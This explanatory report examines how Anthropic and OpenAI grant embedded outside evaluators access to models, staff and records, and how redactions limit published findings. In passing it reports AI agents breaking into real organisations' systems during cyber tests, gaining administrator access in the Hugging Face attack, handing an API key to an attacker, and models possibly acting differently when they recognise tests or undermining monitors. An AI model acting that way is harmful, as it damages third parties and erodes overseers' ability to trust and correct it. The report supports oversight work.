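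The three researchers had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new architectures that could speed up progress while making models harder to understand or control. They believe they were fired for this sort of advocacy. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also warned, in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. They wrote in the letter that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

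Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the episode to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company. On 22 October METR and Redwood described a pilot of this kind at OpenAI. The pilot had ended on 11 August, well before the dismissals, so it can't show whether OpenAI's relationship with METR has suffered since.

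A lab may reasonably require staff to send technical secrets through approved channels, and discipline people who don't. But employees need to know what they may share. An OpenAI employee who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs for unclear reasons will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow. That would reduce outsiders' access even if no contract changed. OpenAI could limit this effect by telling staff which rule the three broke, without repeating the secret.

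### Security

Labs worry that attackers will gain access through an evaluator. They have some grounds for this, since in August METR (2026) described two incidents of its own that it considers near-misses.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in an AI-written app on the server silently disabled its Google login, leaving it open to anyone on the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a company's models, and the agent provided it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model usage, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

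METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of model time and often produce meaningless error messages. There was also no spending limit, because nobody was paying a bill. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

The May incident came closer to what labs fear. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick staff into revealing their credentials. Around the same time, visitors to METR's public website for viewing transcripts could reach unpublished evaluation data through a flaw in the site. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive data, a category that includes output from private models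 and hidden chains of thought.

An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR says the hackers had interacted with the same part of the site in passing, but it found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any non-public data. METR had switched that part off after the tip, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw.

This is METR's own version of events. Its security consultants helped investigate, and several AI companies saw the post before publication and asked for minor wording changes. METR did not have to publish any of this, and outsiders know of no comparable account from most other evaluators. Those evaluators may have had fewer incidents, or they may not have disclosed them.

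METR already had detailed protections when the first incident happened. As of 17 February 2026, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. It gave each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on that model's evaluation could generate or read its output. Staff could log in to most services only from approved devices. New staff practised answering awkward questions, and METR kept a log of slips and near-misses.

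These rules limited the damage in March, because the careless researcher had no sensitive credentials to lose. They didn't prevent the theft, which happened on a machine outside METR's systems. In May the separation failed because sensitive data had ended up in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to an isolated environment, added spending alerts where it could and tightened its rules on personal devices.

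An evaluator's test can also harm people outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet while working in or with a third party's test environment, then broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in that environment. Anthropic had deliberately let the models run without their cyber safeguards. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so keeping evaluations in-house would not remove this danger.

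Security concerns would justify checking an evaluator's security before giving it access, keeping model weights on the lab's servers, and inspecting any environment where a model will run without safeguards. A lab could also ask an evaluator to delay publishing a weakness until the lab has fixed it. Security is no reason for a lab to control a report's conclusions, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that METR considers a risk high.

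### Customer data and legal advice

Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026, but Reuters reported that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

Customers have a strong claim to privacy, since they never agreed to let an outside organisation read their conversations. Giving more people access also creates more ways for thieves to get in. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 attack in which criminals stole access tokens belonging to a chatbot made by Salesloft. The chatbot had permission to connect to other companies' accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records, and the thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of those records.

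Privacy can therefore justify removing names or refusing to hand over conversations in bulk, which matters most for investigations of misuse. A lab's own tests involve no customers, so privacy can't justify withholding their transcripts, except for personal data that an agent happened to pick up or steal. Privacy also doesn't prevent a lab from publishing totals, such as how many conversations its filters flagged.

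Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In the United States, a company that shows legal advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court. A lab can fairly withhold a lawyer's memo on whether it is liable for an attack. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a lab can't use it to withhold server logs or agents' transcripts just because lawyers have reviewed them. If lawyers commission the internal investigation, it is harder to decide what privilege covers, since the company may claim it over much of the analysis.

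The broader fear of liability is a weaker reason to restrict evaluators. Several attorneys general were already interested in July's attack, so a frank outside report could have helped someone bring a case against OpenAI. That risk gives a lab a motive to keep a report vague, but anyone harmed by its system would have a good claim to the same facts.

### Staff time and engineering costs

Helping evaluators takes work, which was OpenAI's reason for not reconstructing the broader data METR requested after the Hugging Face attack. Hurel and colleagues recommend many technical protections for outside access, such as secure computing environments and credentials that expire automatically, and they make the developer responsible for all of them.

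Evaluators' time is also limited, even when they are well funded. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it has only six people at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks some things will go unreviewed.

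These costs can justify limiting the number of evaluators or asking them to prioritize their requests, and might also justify a delay. They are a poor reason to withhold records that the lab has already collected. The work needed to reconstruct other records depends partly on the lab's earlier choices. A lab that stores its agents' transcripts in a searchable form, for example, will need much less staff time for the next investigation.

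### Reputation and the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI backed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

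Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

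Anthropic's reply is consistent with strict control in some negotiations, and OpenAI's with control over parts of a report, so neither rules out what the sources described. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly ask for this term, but its effect depends heavily on what they class as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that information a lab treats as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

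The labs say they want this control mainly to protect trade secrets. It is hard to know how much they also want to protect their reputations, but both have plenty to lose, as they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face report covered emphasis and tone as well as secrets and errors. Evaluators may also soften their wording without being asked. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

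Anthropic has a point that inexperienced reviewers can misread a model's behaviour and publish something unfair. Giving the lab a right to comment and space to publish a reply would deal with most of that. But requiring the lab's approval lets it suppress correct findings as well as mistaken ones. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a set of minimum conditions drawn up by evaluators, which include independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

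### Devices, rooms and grades of access

Labs can address many of the risks without turning evaluators away. Hurel and colleagues start by grading access. They borrow the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but change some of what they cover, such as moving the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. Anyone drafting a contract for "AL1 access" would need to specify which version they meant.

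They then rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without the access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. The table shows some of their ratings.

| What the evaluator gets | Copying the model | Building a similar model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
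|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | Not rated | Low |
| Permission to read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Permission to change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall. They rate access to test results among the safest, but give it a high rating for accidental exposure, and METR's incident in May shows why. The ratings can help a lab choose protections for a particular test instead of refusing it outright. But Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also leave out what an evaluator would learn from each kind of access, so a lab that relied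 on them alone would consider only the risks.

**Lab-owned devices and on-site work.** During the OpenAI pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This keeps the material off the evaluator's own network, so an incident like METR's in May could not expose it. Evaluators can still remember what they read. The lab may also be able to see what they search for, and if they can't keep copies, they have little evidence to offer when the lab disputes a finding.

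Reuters reported that the labs have discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer might deter copying but could also discourage staff from speaking frankly, and METR wants to interview staff privately. A ban on simultaneous work would reduce the chance of an evaluator accidentally revealing one lab's information to a competitor. It would also leave fewer of the already scarce experts available to other labs and make labs harder to compare, and evaluators would still remember what they had learned when they moved to the next lab.

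Codenames and separate teams limit how many secrets one careless person knows, provided that everyone files information in the right place. METR also asks its staff not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information. Outside official statements, they should avoid saying even that no lab has a model close to doing a certain task. This protects the labs' secrets, but staff who know that a public claim is wrong may have to leave it uncorrected.

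A lab can set technical limits on an evaluator's access, such as credentials that expire, permissions that cover only one test, and an environment that blocks exports. These limits work best when the evaluator knows in advance what to look for. In an incident investigation, the important record may be one that nobody thought to include. The framework's table of protections also lacks a separate row for tampering. It does recommend isolating any fine-tuning, but lists this under jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

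**Contracts.** Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses on intellectual property, prompt notice of security breaches and the destruction of data after a test. They also recommend legal protection for evaluators who do research in good faith. A contract gives the lab a remedy after a leak, but it can't make the leaked information secret again. Destroying the data also stops anyone from checking the analysis later. Their table of protections includes no way to resolve a disagreement about what counts as confidential, so the lab decides unless the contract provides one. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this by letting METR publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

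## What access do embedded evaluators get at Anthropic and OpenAI?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a looser pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

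Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

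Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the lab is about to release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company long before release, such as by trying to poison the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on company practices that an evaluator cannot learn about just by questioning the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to a warning.

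Anthropic has since given METR access close to an employee's. OpenAI's agreements are narrower, and at least one of its evaluators has said so publicly.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic wants its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

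Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, so evaluators examine the evidence on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. This works only if the evaluators see nearly everything and readers know that Anthropic didn't choose the conclusions.

Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

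- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- In the top tier, they get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Because the review is public knowledge, people would notice if it never appeared, but it would be much harder for them to notice if Anthropic had made softening a paragraph a condition of approval.

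Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR has the right to question a redaction publicly. It could write, for example, that Anthropic had cut a number from a passage on monitoring and that readers needed it to judge the passage.

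Accounts differ on whether METR sees this material. Reuters reports that all three categories remain off limits to METR, while UA.News describes them as things Anthropic can remove from a report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic decides case by case whether to share architecture. The difference matters because an evaluator who knows a secret can allow for it when judging a risk, even if the published report must omit it.

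Boero also reports that the six are walled off from their colleagues at METR. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's secrets will reach people who work with OpenAI. It presumably also stops the team from asking those colleagues how another lab handled the same problem.

METR had worked inside Anthropic before on a smaller scale. METR says that earlier in 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic co-founder says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from the embedded programme.

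### Accenture's commercial ties

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, almost a month before it announced METR's access. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work of evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over the next five years.

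Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluation, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors have to follow laws and professional standards that don't yet have an equivalent for embedded evaluators.

Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. A harsh finding about Claude could worry clients who already use it, or put others off a project that Accenture hoped to run. Anthropic presents this deployment experience as an advantage, since Accenture knows how large organisations use AI. That knowledge is probably useful for testing safeguards, but less obviously useful for deciding whether Anthropic should have stopped a training run.

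In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet the requirement not to depend on one customer. But that requirement doesn't cover Accenture's interest in AI sales generally, which would remain even if a government paid for the evaluation.

Accenture does not have the same terms as METR, at least for now. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

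### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI tried a form of embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. The exercise overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation but had separate terms. Reuters reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, and that someone accompanied them on site.

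The terms for publication were much tighter than the terms for access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers had no way to know whether OpenAI had cut anything important. Some of the evaluators' earlier evaluations had allowed such disclosure. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

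### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. In the post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, but what each assessor gets depends on what it and OpenAI agree it needs.

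Apollo has the broadest remit of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. They will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
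- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect this.

For the claim about training, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can see the rewards models received in training and, where available, their reasoning. This would let Apollo check whether OpenAI had accidentally rewarded a model for hiding something, a kind of question the Hugging Face agreement excluded. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods.

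METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so a run produces a huge number of records of what the model tried. METR can read these records, query checkpoints from the run and see what OpenAI's monitors recorded. It sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches as it learns more. OpenAI says it intends to do this assessment, and describes a further METR test of its monitoring system as "preliminarily agreed".

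Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and including the Christmas holidays. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read raw chains of thought. They can also review selected tests, many old transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

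Goodfire will instead analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. This white-box work on a closed model is technically ambitious. OpenAI says the main audience for the findings is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. The work may make the models safer, but it is not mainly a check on OpenAI's claims.

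None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the staff chat system, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for the assessors at OpenAI. It leaves out Goodfire, whose terms are the vaguest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
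|---|---|---|
| Models | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Apollo: selected public and unreleased models, with checkpoints. METR: checkpoints from one run. Transluce: a handful of models |
| Documents and code | As above, without customer data or legally privileged information; limits on architecture | Apollo: relevant code, data and test results. METR: records from one run. Transluce: selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
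| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Internal messages | Reuters reports no separate rule | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Duration | Reuters reports no end date | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Publication | No approval needed | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: one report, with no results about internal-only models |
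| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, devices and workspace |

METR accepts free model use from labs. This is less of a problem than accepting a fee, because an evaluator cannot pay salaries with it, but a lab could still withdraw it.

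### What OpenAI can withhold

OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists these grounds but omits a limit that Apollo negotiated. According to UA.News, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they could make the company look bad. The same limit applies to publication. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo wrote that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

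This promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce. If a training method taught a model to deceive its users, the details of that method would be both embarrassing to OpenAI and valuable to a competitor. OpenAI could honestly cite intellectual property as a reason to withhold them, and nobody outside the company could tell how much embarrassment had also influenced the decision.

Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. It calls these rights "meta-transparency" because they let it disclose the limits on what it can disclose.

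### When an employee tells Apollo something important

Apollo's rules on staff interviews are the most unusual part of its agreement. An OpenAI engineer might, for example, want to tell an Apollo assessor that a monitor was off for two days during a training run, and that nobody has checked what the model did in that time.

If an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved as a contact approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list of approved contacts. But an engineer worried about the company's reaction would probably prefer it not to know about the conversation.

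Even if the engineer is on the list and tells Apollo about the missing two days, Apollo cannot publish that information without either a formal attestation from OpenAI or its own independent evidence.

Apollo could look for that evidence in the monitoring records. If the run falls within Apollo's scope and the records show a two-day gap, it can report the gap as its own finding. OpenAI might ask it to remove confidential details, such as an extract from the records, but could not ask it to drop the finding for being unfavourable. Apollo could also tell readers how removing those details affected their ability to judge the claim.

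If the relevant records are out of scope, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can publish that fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers might then learn that Apollo could not establish whether monitoring had covered the whole run, but they would not learn that an engineer had said it hadn't.

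There are sensible reasons for a rule like this. The engineer might be mistaken, or might not know that a second monitor had been running. An attestation is also worth more than an anonymous remark, because the company would have to answer for it if it proved false. And some employees may speak more freely if they know that Apollo can't publish what they say straight away.

But when Apollo requests an attestation, it also reveals to OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few approved employees knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. Korbak, Wang and Balesni point out in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that, since the three dismissals, staff may also be unsure what they are allowed to say. A list of approved contacts makes clear to the people on it whom they may talk to, but it does little for someone who isn't on it and has seen something worrying.

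At Anthropic, METR would face fewer obstacles. The engineer could talk to METR as they would to a colleague, and METR would not need approval to publish. The categories of customer data, legal advice and model architecture would not give Anthropic a reason to remove the fact that a monitor was off for two days.

### Disputes, conflicts of interest and publication

OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Under Transluce's agreement, for example, a disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee receives the full, unredacted findings, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management will see anything the public version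 leaves out. However, the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure, and the three dismissed researchers had to appeal to it too.

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before they take certain other work. These are useful because the field is small and people move between evaluators and labs. Balesni, for instance, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, where he worked on alignment tests. Evaluators may hold back criticism of a company they hope to work for, and a waiting period makes this less tempting. The right to approve individual assessors is harder to defend, because OpenAI could use it to exclude a persistent critic and cite security as the reason.

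Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. Its published report would cover only released models, which might look much better, so a reassuring report would not rule out such behaviour in internal-only models.

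### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Most of the criticism is about the gap between the agreements and Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She values these conversations because they show evaluators what they have missed. Slack access would help in the same way, because assessors who search staff conversations might find a problem that nobody had mentioned. If they rely on a document request written by someone else, they see only what that person thought to ask for.

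Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The first objection is well founded. Different terms are less suspicious in themselves, since a group that checks old tests needs different data from one that studies a training run, but they make it harder for readers to judge how much to rely on each report.

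Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable questions when nobody was forcing it to act, and that people should welcome this. But he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning that commitment, which he thinks looks like a retreat. He still hopes OpenAI will use the pilot to move towards something better.

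Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors are getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" the company's researchers use. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. She also said OpenAI has a process for giving assessors statements about what they have learned informally.

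Ahmad's description may be accurate for the parts that each assessor can reach. Outsiders have rarely seen unreleased models, raw chains of thought or training rewards. But "employee-like" implies broad access as well as deep access, and an employee with no Slack and a list of approved colleagues would struggle to do the job.

The lack of standards is a weak excuse for the gap, because Anthropic faced the same problem and still gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it wants to start small, particularly after a summer of security failures. That would justify a pilot, but Altman's promise would still be unfulfilled.

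### What the evaluators had asked for

METR published its proposals on 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reports that it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Of these requests, OpenAI has moved furthest on openness. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. By November, Apollo and Transluce had the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI has moved much less on interviews, since it chooses whom Apollo can speak to.

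METR's proposal for alignment assessments goes further. It describes how evaluators could work out the worst things a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. For this, METR would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones, including training code and the simulation tools in which the company's models are trained. An evaluator could use these to rerun a model under changed conditions.

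OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment with METR will be "less expansive" than this. OpenAI describes access to checkpoints, records of the run and monitoring data, but does not mention training code or simulation tools. This is still an improvement on August, when METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. With checkpoints, METR can at least test how a model from this run behaves in new situations.

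The two main minimum conditions in the evaluators' open letter are that evaluators control their own findings and are protected from retaliation. METR's terms at Anthropic largely meet the first condition, apart from the redactions. Transluce's terms meet it only for released models, and SecureBio's do not meet it, because SecureBio needs approval to publish. Transluce's published terms don't include protection from retaliation. For example, OpenAI could decline the larger assessment planned for early 2027 without giving a reason. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers will be able to compare them with other evaluators' conditions.

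*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, recommends that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Apollo's two reports from a four-month project would be frequent enough, but Apollo's and Transluce's projects both have end dates, and OpenAI may start a new training run the week after they leave. GovAI also recommends that assessments cover model alignment, the monitoring of agents inside the company, and the security controls that limit what those agents can do. OpenAI's four assessors cover alignment and monitoring, but none focuses mainly on security controls, even though agents gained administrator access in the summer.

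## What can readers conclude from a redacted evaluation?

Nearly every agreement between a lab and an outside evaluator lets the lab remove something from the published report. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a lab's monitoring would probably catch an AI agent that tried to sabotage its own training. In the full report, the evaluator adds that the monitor caught 46 of 50 staged attempts, and describes the four it missed. A reader of that version can ask whether 50 attempts were enough, or whether the four misses have something in common that a real saboteur could exploit.

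If the lab cuts the numbers and the description from an evaluation but leaves the conclusion unchanged, readers can no longer check that conclusion. They have to trust that the evaluator saw enough, understood it, and felt free to report it. That can be reasonable, just as most patients trust a doctor's reading of a scan. But readers who disagree about the conclusion can't use the evidence to settle it.

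Readers lose more from redaction when the evidence is ambiguous, because a second evaluator might have reached a different conclusion and the public has no way to find out. When the evidence is clear, almost any competent evaluator would reach the same conclusion, so it matters little who examined it.

### How information goes missing

Readers lose the least information from a redaction when the evaluator marks it and describes what was removed. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators paraphrased the quotations that OpenAI would not let them print, so readers still got the gist of the agents' reasoning. An evaluator can also say whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

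An unexplained redaction shows only that something is missing and where. If a risk report lists ten incidents and blacks out one completely, the hidden incident could be the most serious, or it could just have a customer's details in every line. Someone who has read the full text could help readers a lot by saying that the hidden incident is no worse than the others.

Other omissions are not marked in the text. In OpenAI's summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not disclose whether the company had redacted their summary. More often, a subject is missing because it was never in scope. The Hugging Face report does not cover how training produced the agents' behaviour, because the agreement did not let the investigators study that question.

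A lab that writes its own risk report can also leave evidence out from the start. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied on unpublished evidence. The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a report is, because a lab that marks every cut can look more secretive than one that never included the awkward material.

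### METR's earlier reviews

METR has handled redactions in several ways since it began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, so METR could compare the two versions. It found the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified.

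That comparison shows whether the hidden text would change the argument, which readers cannot check themselves. It can't show whether Anthropic left something out of both versions. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and listed the differences between its reviews (METR, 2026). It recommended the first review because that one covered the report as Anthropic had originally sent it. Publishing both is useful because, if a lab quietly improves its report after an evaluator complains, a review of the final version alone will make the original look better than it was.

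Anthropic cut five passages from the public version, but METR could read all of them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also worried that the model might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Readers can check that part of the reasoning without seeing the five passages.

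In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how much they used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, its framing, and the level of detail in the questions, which Anthropic had shared with METR privately. Access to unpublished material can therefore lead to a harsher public verdict, and readers deciding whether to trust METR elsewhere can count this review in its favour.

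### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, also from May 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside four competing labs could intentionally cause harm there, examining the agents' abilities, possible motives and opportunities. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR gave them notice before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information in response to their comments.

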